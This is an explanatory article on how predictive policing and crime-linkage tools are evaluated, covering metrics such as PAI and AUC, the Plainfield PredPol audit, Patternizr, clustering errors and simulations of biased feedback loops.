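A model can fit the records it learned from and still forecast badly, so researchers test it on records held back from training. These should come from a later period than the training records. Albors Zumel and colleagues trained on the first 90 per cent of their study period, tested on the last 10 per cent and removed the training sequences that overlapped with the test records.

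The most common score is the hit rate, the share of all crimes in the test period that fell inside the marked areas. It is the same as recall, and a map can raise it simply by marking more of the city. The predictive accuracy index (PAI) corrects for this by dividing the hit rate by the share of the city's area that the map marked:

PAI = (crimes in marked area / all crimes) / (marked area / whole area)

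Marking cells at random would give an index of 1 on average. In a hypothetical city of 100 square kilometres with 1,000 burglaries in the test month, a model ranks the cells from most to least risky.

| Area marked | Burglaries inside | Hit rate | Share of area | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 80 | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| 5 km² | 250 | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| 20 km² | 600 | 60% | 20% | 3 |

All three rows come from the same model, so a developer can report a high hit rate by choosing the bottom row or a high PAI by choosing the top row. The index is useful only for comparing models that mark the same amount of ground. A related measure, the prediction efficiency index, compares the result with the best possible one. If the worst 5 square kilometres of this city turned out to contain 400 burglaries, the model's forecast, which marked 5 square kilometres containing 250, would score 250/400, or 0.63.

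Reports of a model's accuracy often leave out how much of the area it marked as high-risk. According to a New Scientist report that Innovations for Poverty Action quoted, the early Los Angeles model predicted the place and time of 25 per cent of a day's burglaries. That would be impressive if the model marked 1 per cent of the area, but no better than chance if it marked a quarter.

### How cell size and time window change the score

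*Crime Forecasting* (2025) divides Philadelphia into 42 cells, each 5 kilometres square, and lists 325 crimes for 1 January 2021, spread across 29 of the cells. Predicting crime in every cell would have given a precision of 69 per cent and perfect recall that day. PredPol used much smaller boxes, 500 feet across. Philadelphia covers about 347 square kilometres, or roughly 15,000 such boxes, so the same 325 crimes could have occurred in at most 2 per cent of them. Forecasting a single type of crime over half a day would lower that share much further.

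The definition of a hit can have a similar effect. *CrimeMind* (2025), which simulates a city's crime with language models, defines the real hot spots as the areas that together hold half of all crime, typically a fifth of the city's areas. It then checks how many of them are among the simulation's top-ranked areas. One version of the score includes twice as many top-ranked areas as there are hot spots, so picking areas at random would find about 40 per cent of the hot spots.

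In the four-city test, the neural network of Albors Zumel and colleagues flagged more than 65 per cent of the cells with crime in every city (its recall), but fewer than 10 per cent of the cells it flagged had crime (its precision). Logistic regression and a random forest flagged fewer than 30 per cent of the cells with crime. Adding data on how many people were around improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 1 to 7 per cent. The comparison left out self-exciting models such as PredPol's, so it doesn't show that deep learning beats them.

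Precision rose to about 50 per cent when the researchers also counted a forecast as correct if a crime happened in any adjoining cell. They argue that this is fair because an officer can walk to the middle of the next cell in five to eight minutes, and because police departments blur the locations in public crime data. But each forecast then covers up to nine cells, or 1.8 square kilometres, which makes it more likely to count as correct. The researchers do not recommend using the forecasts to allocate police, which they warn could lead to unjustified over-policing.

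Very small cells can also make crime look more concentrated than it is. In 2026 the UK government published a plan to halve knife crime, with a map that divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres each. All the knife crime that police recorded between April 2024 and March 2025 fell in under 2.5 per cent of them. The plan calls this pattern "stark", but police record only around 50,000 knife offences a year. Even if those offences were scattered at random, they would fall in only about 3.4 per cent of the hexagons, and many hexagons are farmland where nobody would expect a knife crime. The 2.5 per cent amounts to some 36,500 hexagons, which average between one and two offences a year each.

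The useful concentration of offences is in the hexagons with the highest counts. In parts of central London, a single hexagon had more than 45 offences. In Lambeth, police and the council examined two of the worst hexagons and found that mobile phone robberies were the main cause. They also found where people hid knives.

The 2.5 per cent figure describes where past crime happened. To test the map as a forecast, analysts would have to choose the hexagons from one year's records and count the next year's offences inside them. According to the plan, knife crime clusters in the same small areas over several years, which suggests that the map would do fairly well in such a test, but the plan gives no test result. The government has provisionally set aside £15 million over three years to improve the mapping, partly with AI. Its 2025 announcement, *AI to help police catch criminals before they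 strike*, describes a much broader planned system that would combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders".

### The "90 per cent" from Chicago

In 2022 the University of Chicago announced a model by Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues that became known for predicting crime a week ahead with 90 per cent accuracy. The model divides a city into tiles about 1,000 feet across and records whether a violent or a property crime happened in each tile each day. It then searches for pairs of tiles where events in one help to forecast events in the other up to 60 days later. From about 2.6 billion possible links in Chicago, it keeps the helpful ones and combines them into a risk score for each tile. The model can learn a link between tiles on opposite sides of the city, whereas PredPol's method assumes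 that a crime mainly raises the risk nearby.

The 90 per cent is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For one tile, the AUC is the probability that the model scored a random day with a crime higher than a random day without one. Guessing would give 50 per cent and a perfect ranking 100. The team averaged the AUC over tiles. An AUC of 90 per cent shows that the model ranks days well, but it doesn't mean that nine in ten forecasts come true. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate of crime, so police can't tell from it how many false alarms they would get.

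The study reports precision, the share of forecasts that were right, separately. At the most favourable threshold, it ranged from 35 to 52 per cent across seven cities, depending on the city and the type of crime. Two choices raised these figures. The team counted a forecast as correct if the crime came a day early or a day late, and it dropped the quietest tiles, which offer the most opportunities for false alarms. In Chicago, those were tiles with crime on fewer than 5 per cent of days. The study also reports plain accuracy of 93 to 94 per cent for Chicago, but a program that never forecast any crime would have scored nearly the same, because the average tile had a crime of either type on only about 7 or 8 per cent of days.

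In 2017 the National Institute of Justice held a contest to forecast crime in Portland, Oregon, over periods from one week to three months. Rotaru's team tested the Chicago model on the same task years later, and it beat the best entry in 119 of 120 categories. However, the contestants had to submit their forecasts before the crimes happened, while Rotaru's team worked with the outcomes already public. A test on old records is weaker evidence than a real forecast, even if the team did not tune the model to the known outcomes.

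Albors Zumel and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts in three of the same cities and found precision below 10 per cent, although their cells were about twice as large. Their test does not refute the Chicago result, because it used half-days, included quiet cells and covered a different set of crimes, but it suggests that the earlier precision would fall a long way in conditions closer to a patrol shift across a whole city. Chattopadhyay called the Chicago model "not magical" and promotes it as a tool for simulating how a city responds to change. When his team simulated a 10 per cent rise in crime, predicted arrests rose by about 15 per cent in the best-off areas and fell by about 30 per cent elsewhere, which the team interprets as a sign of biased enforcement.

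### The Plainfield test

Forecasts sold to police are hard for outsiders to test because, if officers patrol a marked box and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Plainfield, a New Jersey city of around 54,000 people, nearly avoided this problem because its police bought PredPol but hardly used it. The news outlet The Markup obtained the city's forecasts, crime reports and patrol records for 25 February to 18 December 2018 and reported the results in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

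The software made 23,760 forecasts in that period, about 80 a day. Each was for one type of crime in a box of about 500 feet during a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Officers visited 129 of the boxes during the forecast period, which the department said was a coincidence. The Markup excluded those and checked the remaining 23,631. It counted a forecast as correct if police later had a report of that type of crime in that box and shift, and it enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

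| | Forecasts | Precision | Crimes reported | Crimes forecast | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 | 14% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 | 7% |
| All forecast types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 | 10% |

Some of the robbery and assault forecasts overlapped, so 32 forecasts matched the 20 crimes. The Markup also tried a much looser rule that accepted any type of crime, including public drinking and drug possession. Under that rule, 18 per cent of the forecasts matched a report.

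Victims don't report every crime, so some predictions counted as false alarms may have been correct. The Markup cites a federal estimate that 41 per cent of victims of violent crime went to the police. If victims inside the boxes reported at the same rate, the true precision for robbery and assault would be about 1.4 per cent, which is still very low.

The software made too many forecasts for high precision to be possible. Plainfield had about one crime a day of the types forecast, but the software marked 80 boxes a day. Even if it had correctly forecast all 139 robberies and assaults with one box each, 5,583 of its 5,722 forecasts would still have been wrong, a precision of 2.4 per cent. A force could raise precision by requesting fewer boxes, but the dropped boxes might have contained some of the 20 crimes.

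The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". A rough calculation from its figures suggests that this is fair for the burglary forecasts but understates how well the robbery and assault forecasts did. The forecasts covered around 360 places, which over 297 days gives about 228,000 periods of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The robbery and assault forecasts covered 2.5 per cent of those periods, so random forecasts would have caught three or four of the 139 crimes. The software caught 20, which is a PAI of nearly 6 if periods at a place stand in for area. The burglary forecasts covered 4.4 per cent of the periods, so random forecasts would have caught about five burglaries, and the software caught eight. The calculation assumes that the 360 places covered the whole city. If they covered less of it, the PAI would be higher for both sets of forecasts.

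### What a plain hot spot map would have scored

The software cost Plainfield $20,500 for its first year and should do more than beat chance. Because police already know where crime is common, the useful comparison is with a free hot spot map. The Markup did not make that comparison, but it cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of the blocks. If robbery and assault in Plainfield were equally concentrated, a map that permanently marked the worst 2.5 per cent of places would cover at least 28 per cent of these crimes, or about 39 of the 139. That is twice as many as the software correctly predicted, but the map's precision would still be only about 0.7 per cent.

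The estimate overstates the map's precision, because the Seattle study identified the worst blocks after the fact and Plainfield had too few robberies in a year to form such a stable pattern. But it shows that precision below 1 per cent is normal for rare crimes in small boxes and short periods. The Plainfield figures are strong evidence that a forecast is a poor reason to expect a crime in a particular box on a particular shift, but they do not show whether the software was better or worse than an ordinary map. The Markup has published its data and code, so other researchers could test this.

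Even with low precision, thousands of forecasts are certain to produce a few matches that can be presented as successes. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said that a restaurant robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted location. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed and approved the ideas behind the model in 2011, told The Markup that false alarms do more than waste time, because "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there". The company did not respond to the findings, but it had warned police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime, after they complained that officers could make similar predictions from experience.

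*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with two hot spot maps, one based on a month of crime records and the other on a year or more. Each method used real records from Baltimore to place 40 or 400 simulated officers each day for 300 days. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. The score was the share of crimes the officers detected, assuming that each officer in a neighbourhood had an even chance of noticing a crime there.

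Averaged over the whole period, PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven of the eight scenarios, but on the last day the long-term map led in six. These results reflect a feedback loop as well as forecasting skill, because after the first day each method's forecasts relied partly on what its own officers had detected. The methods used the same real records only on the first day, when PredPol's method led in four scenarios. The one-month map had the lowest average accuracy in six scenarios, so a force that wants a simple map would probably do better with at least a year of records.

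## How software links crimes, people and reports into groups

Threat clustering, unlike forecasting, works on cases that police already know about, usually to find those committed by the same person. If investigators can show that one person committed five burglaries, they can pool the evidence from all five. Most of the software starts by comparing cases in pairs. Very few pairs belong together, so false alarms are as much of a problem as they are in passenger screening.

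### Scoring pairs of crimes

Two burglaries through a forced door have something in common, but so do thousands of others. A useful score has to reflect both how similar two crimes are and how unusual the similarity is. Porter (2014), in *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage*, does this with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = chance of the similarities if one offender did both / chance of the similarities if different offenders did

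If half of all burglars force their way in, two unrelated burglaries will both involve force 25 per cent of the time. If the figure for two burglaries by the same offender is 40 per cent, the Bayes factor is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6, which is weak evidence that the same person committed both. If only 1 per cent of burglars come through the roof, two unrelated burglaries will share that feature 0.01 per cent of the time. If two burglaries by the same offender share it 0.5 per cent of the time, the Bayes factor is 50. The simplest model multiplies the Bayes factors for all the features, as though the features were independent.

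Porter tested this on 946 solved break-ins from 2006 in Baltimore County, Maryland. They form 446,985 pairs, of which 564 had an offender in common. Because there were about 790 unlinked pairs for each linked one, a shared offender is the more likely explanation only when a pair's Bayes factor is above 790. The simplest model found 82 per cent of the linked pairs but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the unlinked ones. That amounts to about 460 correct links and 22,300 false ones, a precision of 2 per cent. Precision was far higher at the top of the ranking, where 94 of a more complex model's 100 highest-scoring pairs were real links. Nearly all of that model's ability to identify links came from the distance and time between break-ins, and almost none came from the method of entry.

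Sexual offences by strangers are harder to link. Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used records from Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) in *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network*. Their neural network compresses up to 446 yes-or-no facts about an offence into eight numbers, and training moves offences by the same person closer together. They trained it on solved offences from 1990 to 2021 and tested it on 1,165 from 2021 to 2025, where 68 of the 678,030 possible pairs were linked. The versions below differ in how experts merged the facts into broader categories.

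| Who chose the categories | Links found (of 68) | Wrong links | Share of all pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA analysts | 53 | 399,461 | 59% |
| Analysts and psychologists combined | 39 | 163,253 | 24% |
| Forensic psychologists | 29 | 97,013 | 14% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the system can cut manual review by up to 80 per cent while keeping over half of the real links. The middle row comes close to that, but it still has about 4,200 wrong links for each right one. The AUC of the version in the bottom row fell from 84 per cent on the older crimes to 66 per cent on the newer ones. Zhan and colleagues point to changes in behaviour around the pandemic as an explanation. They also warn that the model learned from solved series, many linked by DNA, and that unsolved crimes may differ.

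### Patternizr's features and tests

Patternizr, the New York tool, uses a random forest to compare each pair of crimes on 39 features. Eight features concern location, seven concern time, nine cover categories such as weapon and type of premises, five cover the numbers and descriptions of the people involved, and ten cover the written text. A match on a rare category counts for more than a match on a common one. One feature measures the time between an arrest for the earlier crime and the date of the later one, which gives a clue to whether the offender was in custody.

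If Chohlas-Wood and Levine had trained their model on random unlinked pairs, most of which are far apart, it would have learned little except that nearby crimes belong together. They added unlinked pairs that were close in space or time until the other features mattered roughly as much as distance. In the resulting burglary data, 0.2 per cent of pairs were linked, about 25,000 times the real share. The model's score is still suitable for ranking crimes, but because of this difference, a score of 80 per cent does not mean an 80 per cent chance that two crimes are linked.

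The main test used 150 patterns of each crime type that the model had not seen. It gave the model one crime from each pattern and measured where the model ranked the other crimes in that pattern.

| | Whole pattern ranked above all other crimes | At least one match in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% | 82% |
| Robbery | 26% | 78% |
| Grand larceny | 27% | 76% |

Patterns in the training data averaged about three crimes. Rebuilding one is a strong result because it usually means putting two crimes at the top of a list of hundreds of thousands. Patternizr also typically did better than a simple search through the same precinct's crimes, starting with those closest in time.

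However, the test treated analysts' past decisions as the correct answers. If the software finds a link that analysts missed, it is counted as an error, so Chohlas-Wood and Levine think their figures understate performance. The figures can also overstate performance, because the model learned from the same kind of decisions and can score well by repeating analysts' habits and mistakes, such as overlooking links across town.

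Every test also began with a crime that had a match. In the records, only about 30,000 of the 200,000 to 400,000 crimes of each type belonged to a known pattern, but Patternizr always lists the most similar crimes, even when none is a true match. The tests therefore can't measure how often an analyst builds a false pattern after seeing ten plausible but wrong results. In the first half of 2018, analysts and officers ran about 400 crimes a week through the software, and analysts created more than 90 preliminary patterns a week. Chohlas-Wood and Levine do not report how many of these patterns the specialist units approved.

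In a check for racial disparity, no racial group appeared in the suspect descriptions more often among pairs that scored above 0.5 than among random pairs of crimes. This is reassuring about the model itself, but random pairs already reflect any bias in whom victims describe and what police record. The check also measured only how often each group appeared, not whether wrong links affected one group more than others.

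In a newer study, *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six NCA analysts in 16 sessions with a tool that ranks possible links to a sexual offence. In 12 sessions, the analysts checked the suggestions by opening a separate table of the offenders' behaviour at least ten times, though one analyst opened it only once in each of two sessions. Analysts also noticed that one of the tool's charts showed wrong data. This suggests that experts do not simply accept the ranking. But the researchers made sure that each list of 20 crimes contained a real link, and they did not study whether the analysts picked the right crimes.

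### How one wrong link merges two groups

With Patternizr, a person does the grouping. Other software starts with each crime in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until no two are similar enough to merge. The final groups depend on how the software measures the similarity between two groups.

Suppose one offender committed crimes A, B and C, and another committed D, E and F. Each pair of crimes by the same offender scores 0.9. C and D happen to look alike and score 0.85, and the other eight pairs across the two series score 0.1. The software merges groups that score above 0.7.

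- Single linkage uses the most similar pair, which scores 0.85, so it merges the two series.
- Complete linkage uses the least similar pair, which scores 0.1, so it keeps them apart.
- Average linkage uses the mean of all nine pairs, about 0.18, and also keeps them apart.

Nine of the merged group's 15 pairs are wrong, although the software misjudged only one. Merging a group of 40 with a group of 50 the same way would create 2,000 wrong pairs. But Porter points out that chains can link crimes by an offender who slowly changes methods, or by partners who sometimes work alone, and complete linkage would tend to split those series.

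Records with few details are especially likely to join groups wrongly, because they contain little that could conflict with other records. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) give the example of a restaurant record with only a name, which matches branches in both Portland and Seattle. A police record with a common name and no date of birth could do the same. The researchers tested chaining on six non-police datasets. On one, it raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.32 to 0.89, but on a set of five million records it cut the same measure from 0.67 to 0.002. They conclude that chaining is safe when at least 90 per cent of links are right and creates huge false groups when fewer than half are. By that standard, links from the Baltimore model at 2 per cent precision are too unreliable to chain. Pavani and colleagues' remedy is to directly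 compare up to three records from each group before merging the groups, and to block the merge if any pair conflicts.

### Finding communities in a network

The same problem arises when police draw a network of people or phones, with a line for each contact or joint arrest. Community detection looks for groups with more lines inside them than chance would produce. A common score is modularity, which for a network of m lines is the sum over all groups of

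(lines inside the group / m) − γ × (line ends in the group / 2m)²

The number γ, called the resolution, is usually 1. As points in a network, the six crimes above have seven lines, including the wrong one from C to D. Each true series has three lines inside it and seven of the 14 line ends, so keeping the two series apart scores 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. Merging them scores 7/7 − 1, or 0, so the method keeps them apart despite the wrong line. The widely used Louvain method moves one point at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises the score most, then treats each group as a single point and repeats.

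*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) found that community detection made fewer errors on health records than putting every chain of linked records into one group, including 37 per cent fewer for one set of HIV patients. But an analyst has to choose the resolution, and a higher resolution produces more, smaller groups.

In *Statistical Crime Linkage*, Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) studied romance fraud, in which a swindler pretends to love the victim, using 361 reports to Action Fraud, the UK's fraud reporting centre. On test pairs from solved cases, their preferred model found 15 of 18 links but added 190 false ones. It flagged more than half of all pairs, and its AUC was just under 50 per cent, no better than guessing. They also tuned the model on the test pairs, so even the count of 15 links overstates its performance.

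Judd and colleagues then applied the model to 300 unsolved cases and grouped the results with the Louvain method. Resolutions of 1, 2 and 3 gave 3, 84 and 143 suspects. They chose the resolution that gave 84 because its ratio of victims to suspects matched the ratio in the solved cases. They later called the similar ratio "reassuring", although they had selected the resolution to produce it. Police could not responsibly use any of the three figures to estimate the number of fraudsters.

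### Grouping texts by their numbers

To group texts, software first turns each one into a list of numbers. An older method gives every word a weight that rises with how often it appears in the report and falls with how many other reports contain it. The software then calculates cosine similarity, which for these lists runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions. Patternizr compares accounts of robberies and larcenies this way. Newer language models produce embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, so a report of a "blade" can be close to one of a "knife". Software can then group the texts with the same rules it uses for crimes. The FBI does a related task when it compares a new tip with open ones.

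Similar meaning in two reports is weak evidence of a shared offender, since thousands of reports describe a stolen phone in nearly the same words. Embeddings can also miss exact clues, such as a phone number that appears in two police reports. Pavani and colleagues found that records with the same identifier but different wording might never be compared, and that a separate search for exact matches recovered some of them. Secrecy limits the evidence from real cases. The NCA's confidentiality rules kept Zhan and colleagues from using detailed descriptions of the offences, so their model used only the yes-or-no facts.

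### How mistaken identity spreads

Police also have to determine whether two records in a database describe the same person. The *Reprimand* (2024) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes how West Midlands Police repeatedly mixed up the records of two people with the same name and date of birth. One was known to police as a victim, the other as both a suspect and a victim. Officers looking for one of them over serious domestic violence concerns went to the other's address, and officers also went to the school of the wrong person's child. The force sent one of them a letter revealing that the other had been assaulted.

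Staff separated the records and added warning notes, but the records merged again after the force launched new systems in April 2021 and January 2022. One of the systems had no tool for separating them. The regulator accepted in 2024 that the force had since completed the recommended fix. The *Reprimand* does not attribute the errors to machine learning, but any model that uses such records would reproduce them. A risk score would treat both people's histories as one person's. A network built from the merged record would also connect their contacts. If each person had ten contacts, 100 pairs of strangers would appear to share an acquaintance. Correcting the original record does not correct copies elsewhere, and West Midlands Police gave one of the two people a letter to help with similar errors at other organisations.

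### Scoring groups when nobody knows the truth

When investigators know the true groups, they can score a grouping in several ways. Pairwise measures apply precision and recall to pairs of crimes. *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (2026) explains that pairs joined only through a chain count as well. Purity is the share of crimes that belong to the largest true series in their group. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement on pairs, with 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. These are the scores for the six crimes:

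| Grouping | Precision | Recall | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, DEF (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| AB, CDEF | 57% | 67% | 83% | 0.32 |
| ABCDEF | 40% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Every crime alone | none grouped | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Purity alone is a poor measure because a program that links nothing gets a perfect score, as the bottom row shows. Pairwise measures give most weight to large groups, because a group of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and a group of two contains one.

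Usually no one knows which links are wrong. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) points out that anyone who knew would already have corrected them. Modularity can still show how distinct the groups are, and repeating the analysis with small changes can show whether they are stable, but a stable group can still be wrong. Comparing a sample of records with outside evidence such as DNA is a better check. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) warns that testing only links within the sample misses wrong links to records outside it, which inflates the score. Tests on solved crimes can have this problem. The NCA test left out 972 unsolved offences from the same years, so it could not count wrong links to them.

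### Association and suspicion

Critics object that grouping people treats association as suspicion. Phone calls and shared addresses connect suspects to relatives, neighbours, lawyers and victims, and community detection typically places each of them in a group. In a similar error, the NSA's courier model gave a high score to a journalist who met militants for his work. A German ruling on police data analysis platforms also reflected concern for people with no part in any crime.

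Supporters of crime linkage say it differs from prediction. The R Street Institute counts Patternizr among the more disciplined uses of police data because it connects reported crimes and does not forecast who will offend. The distinction is fair because Patternizr gives no resident a score, and investigators can test a proposed link against video footage, fingerprints or an alibi.

The distinction weakens once police have arrested someone for one of the crimes, because linking an unsolved robbery to a solved one points to a named person. Patternizr lets investigators filter its results by whether police made an arrest. Porter's method can also produce a list of suspects by ranking past offenders by how closely their old crimes resemble an unsolved series. Only people police have already caught can appear on that list, so it could direct attention to them for crimes somebody else committed.

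Porter used the network of joint arrests more cautiously. To train his model, he assumed that crimes by people in unconnected parts of the network were unlinked, but he did not assume that crimes within a connected part shared an offender.

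## What simulations show about biased data and feedback

Forecasting software and crime linkage tools both learn from police records, which include a crime only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it. No city has a complete list of its crimes to compare with these records, so researchers use simulations. They start with a city in which they know or assume the location of every crime, give the software only some of those crimes, and compare its forecasts with the full set.

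### What police records leave out

Police learn of most recorded crime from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims or witnesses made around 80 per cent of reports and police at the scene about 6 per cent. Many victims never contact the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite an American survey in which police had heard about 63 per cent of robberies, 61 per cent of aggravated assaults and 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults.

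Reporting also varies with the place and the people involved. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, assaults in which both victim and offender were Black had the highest reporting rate, at 44 per cent compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other pairings. But in Milwaukee, residents became far less likely to report crimes, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Patrol patterns matter most for offences such as drug possession, because nobody involved has a reason to call the police.

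### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) tested PredPol's published method on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a health survey lets researchers estimate drug use without relying on the police. They compared the police's 2010 drug crime records with an estimate of how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. To make the estimate, they combined a synthetic population matching Oakland's demographics with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health.

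Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white, as in other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's method for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. This disparity came from the police records, before any feedback.

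Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by assuming that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, and adding those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The software then predicted more and more crime in the flagged squares relative to the rest of the city.

The comparison is weakened because the survey estimates where drug users live, while police record where they catch people. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum responds that roughly 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. Street dealing could still explain part of the 200-fold gap, but probably not most of it.

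### The developers' reply

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the product doesn't use drug arrest records. He said it uses reports of crimes such as break-ins, robberies and assaults (Oakland North, *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, 2016). He argued that reports of car theft show where the victims were, and that those victims want more police nearby. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), a study by researchers with links to PredPol, found no significant racial difference in arrests in a Los Angeles trial. The researchers describe the Oakland work as hypothetical. They concede that reported crime may also produce a feedback loop, but say this loop would draw police towards places where residents call for help.

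The reply fits PredPol's later policy better than its early marketing. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) quotes the company listing "drug crime" among "the crimes we predict". By 2017, PredPol had said it used no drug offences, traffic citations or arrests, according to Akpinar and colleagues.

Lum and Isaac respond that their argument applies beyond drugs and PredPol, because any method that learns from uneven records will repeat the unevenness. Their logic is sound, but drug possession is close to a worst case because its records depend so heavily on where officers look, so the size of the Oakland disparity is a poor guide to forecasts of burglary.

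### How patrols run away to one district

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the feedback loop to a model simple enough for a proof. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each day the officer draws a ball from an urn, goes to A if it is red or B if it is black, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The balls stand for recorded crimes, so the district with more records gets more patrols.

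In Ensign and colleagues' example, a visit to district A has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime and a visit to district B has an 11 per cent chance. They count the system as successful if each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime, which for B is 11/21, or 52.4 per cent. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, half the patrols go to B and 52.4 per cent of the new records come from there, which matches B's share of crime. But those records raise B's share of patrols, and B then gains records both because it has slightly more crime and because it gets more visits.

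| Share of patrols in B | Share of newly recorded crimes in B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

In every row, the new records favour B more than the current patrols do, so B's share keeps rising past the correct value. If x is B's share of patrols, and a and b are the chances of finding a crime in A and B, B's share of new records is

bx / (bx + a(1 − x))

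This is larger than x whenever b is larger than a and both districts still get some patrols. The process can therefore settle only when every patrol goes to B, and Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1. If the two crime rates are equal, the patrols still don't tend towards an even split. The final split depends on the starting records and early chance events. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

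The proof describes the long run, which can take extremely long to arrive when crime rates are this close. Without random variation, the ratio of B's records to A's grows only with the eleventh root of B's records. If each area starts with 50 balls, B would reach 90 per cent of patrols only after more than a trillion recorded crimes.

Patrols concentrate in one area much faster when the software discards old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the two Oakland areas that had the most recorded drug crime. They gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day and used the survey estimates as the true crime rates. At those rates, the area with more crime should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share rose towards 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues in which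 PredPol's method produced hot spots within 48 days from crimes scattered at random, and none when the researchers removed the feedback.

Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as crimes discovered by officers, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 52.4 per cent. The busier Oakland area would get about 60 per cent instead of the correct 56.7. These small errors support the developers' point that the source of the data matters. However, when Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's method with a memory of 180 days, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in the data.

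### Discarding records to correct for patrols

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to the time police spend patrolling each area. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in B and the rest in A, the software would ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in B and 10 per cent of those they discover in A.

Over 1,000 days, the officer would find 99 crimes in 900 visits to B and 10 in 100 visits to A. The uncorrected software would estimate that B has about ten times as much crime. The corrected software keeps an average of 9.9 of B's crimes and 9 of A's, which gives the true ratio of 11 to 10. The new records no longer depend on where the officer went, so B's share of patrols falls back towards 52.4 per cent. In the simulations, the corrected forecasts moved close to the right shares, although those from PredPol's method remained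 noisy.

A police force could filter its data this way without changing the vendor's program, but it would need to know which crimes its patrols discovered and how often officers visited each place. It would also lose more than 80 per cent of the discovered crimes in this example. Giving each record less weight where patrols are frequent would have the same effect without deleting any data. Either way, the method assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both districts, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if they don't.

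### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues examined what happens when residents report crime at different rates across districts and arrests play no part. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, for the first half of 2014. In the district of Usaquén, 180 of every 1,000 residents had been victims of a crime and 13 per cent of those victims had reported it, which gives 23 reports. In Kennedy, 130 of every 1,000 had been victims and 28 per cent of them had reported it, which gives 36 reports. Kennedy would therefore look more dangerous in police records.

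The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and victimisation rate, then deleted the share that victims would not have reported. In each of 50 simulations, they trained a model like PredPol's on about four years of data and had it mark the 50 riskiest of the city's one-kilometre squares on each of 189 days. When the model learned from all crimes, it marked about the right number of squares in every district. When it learned only from reported crimes, it marked 20.4 per cent of the correct number in Usaquén and 126.1 per cent in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, the model marked a square only if it had 2.7 times as much actual crime as a marked square in Kennedy needed.

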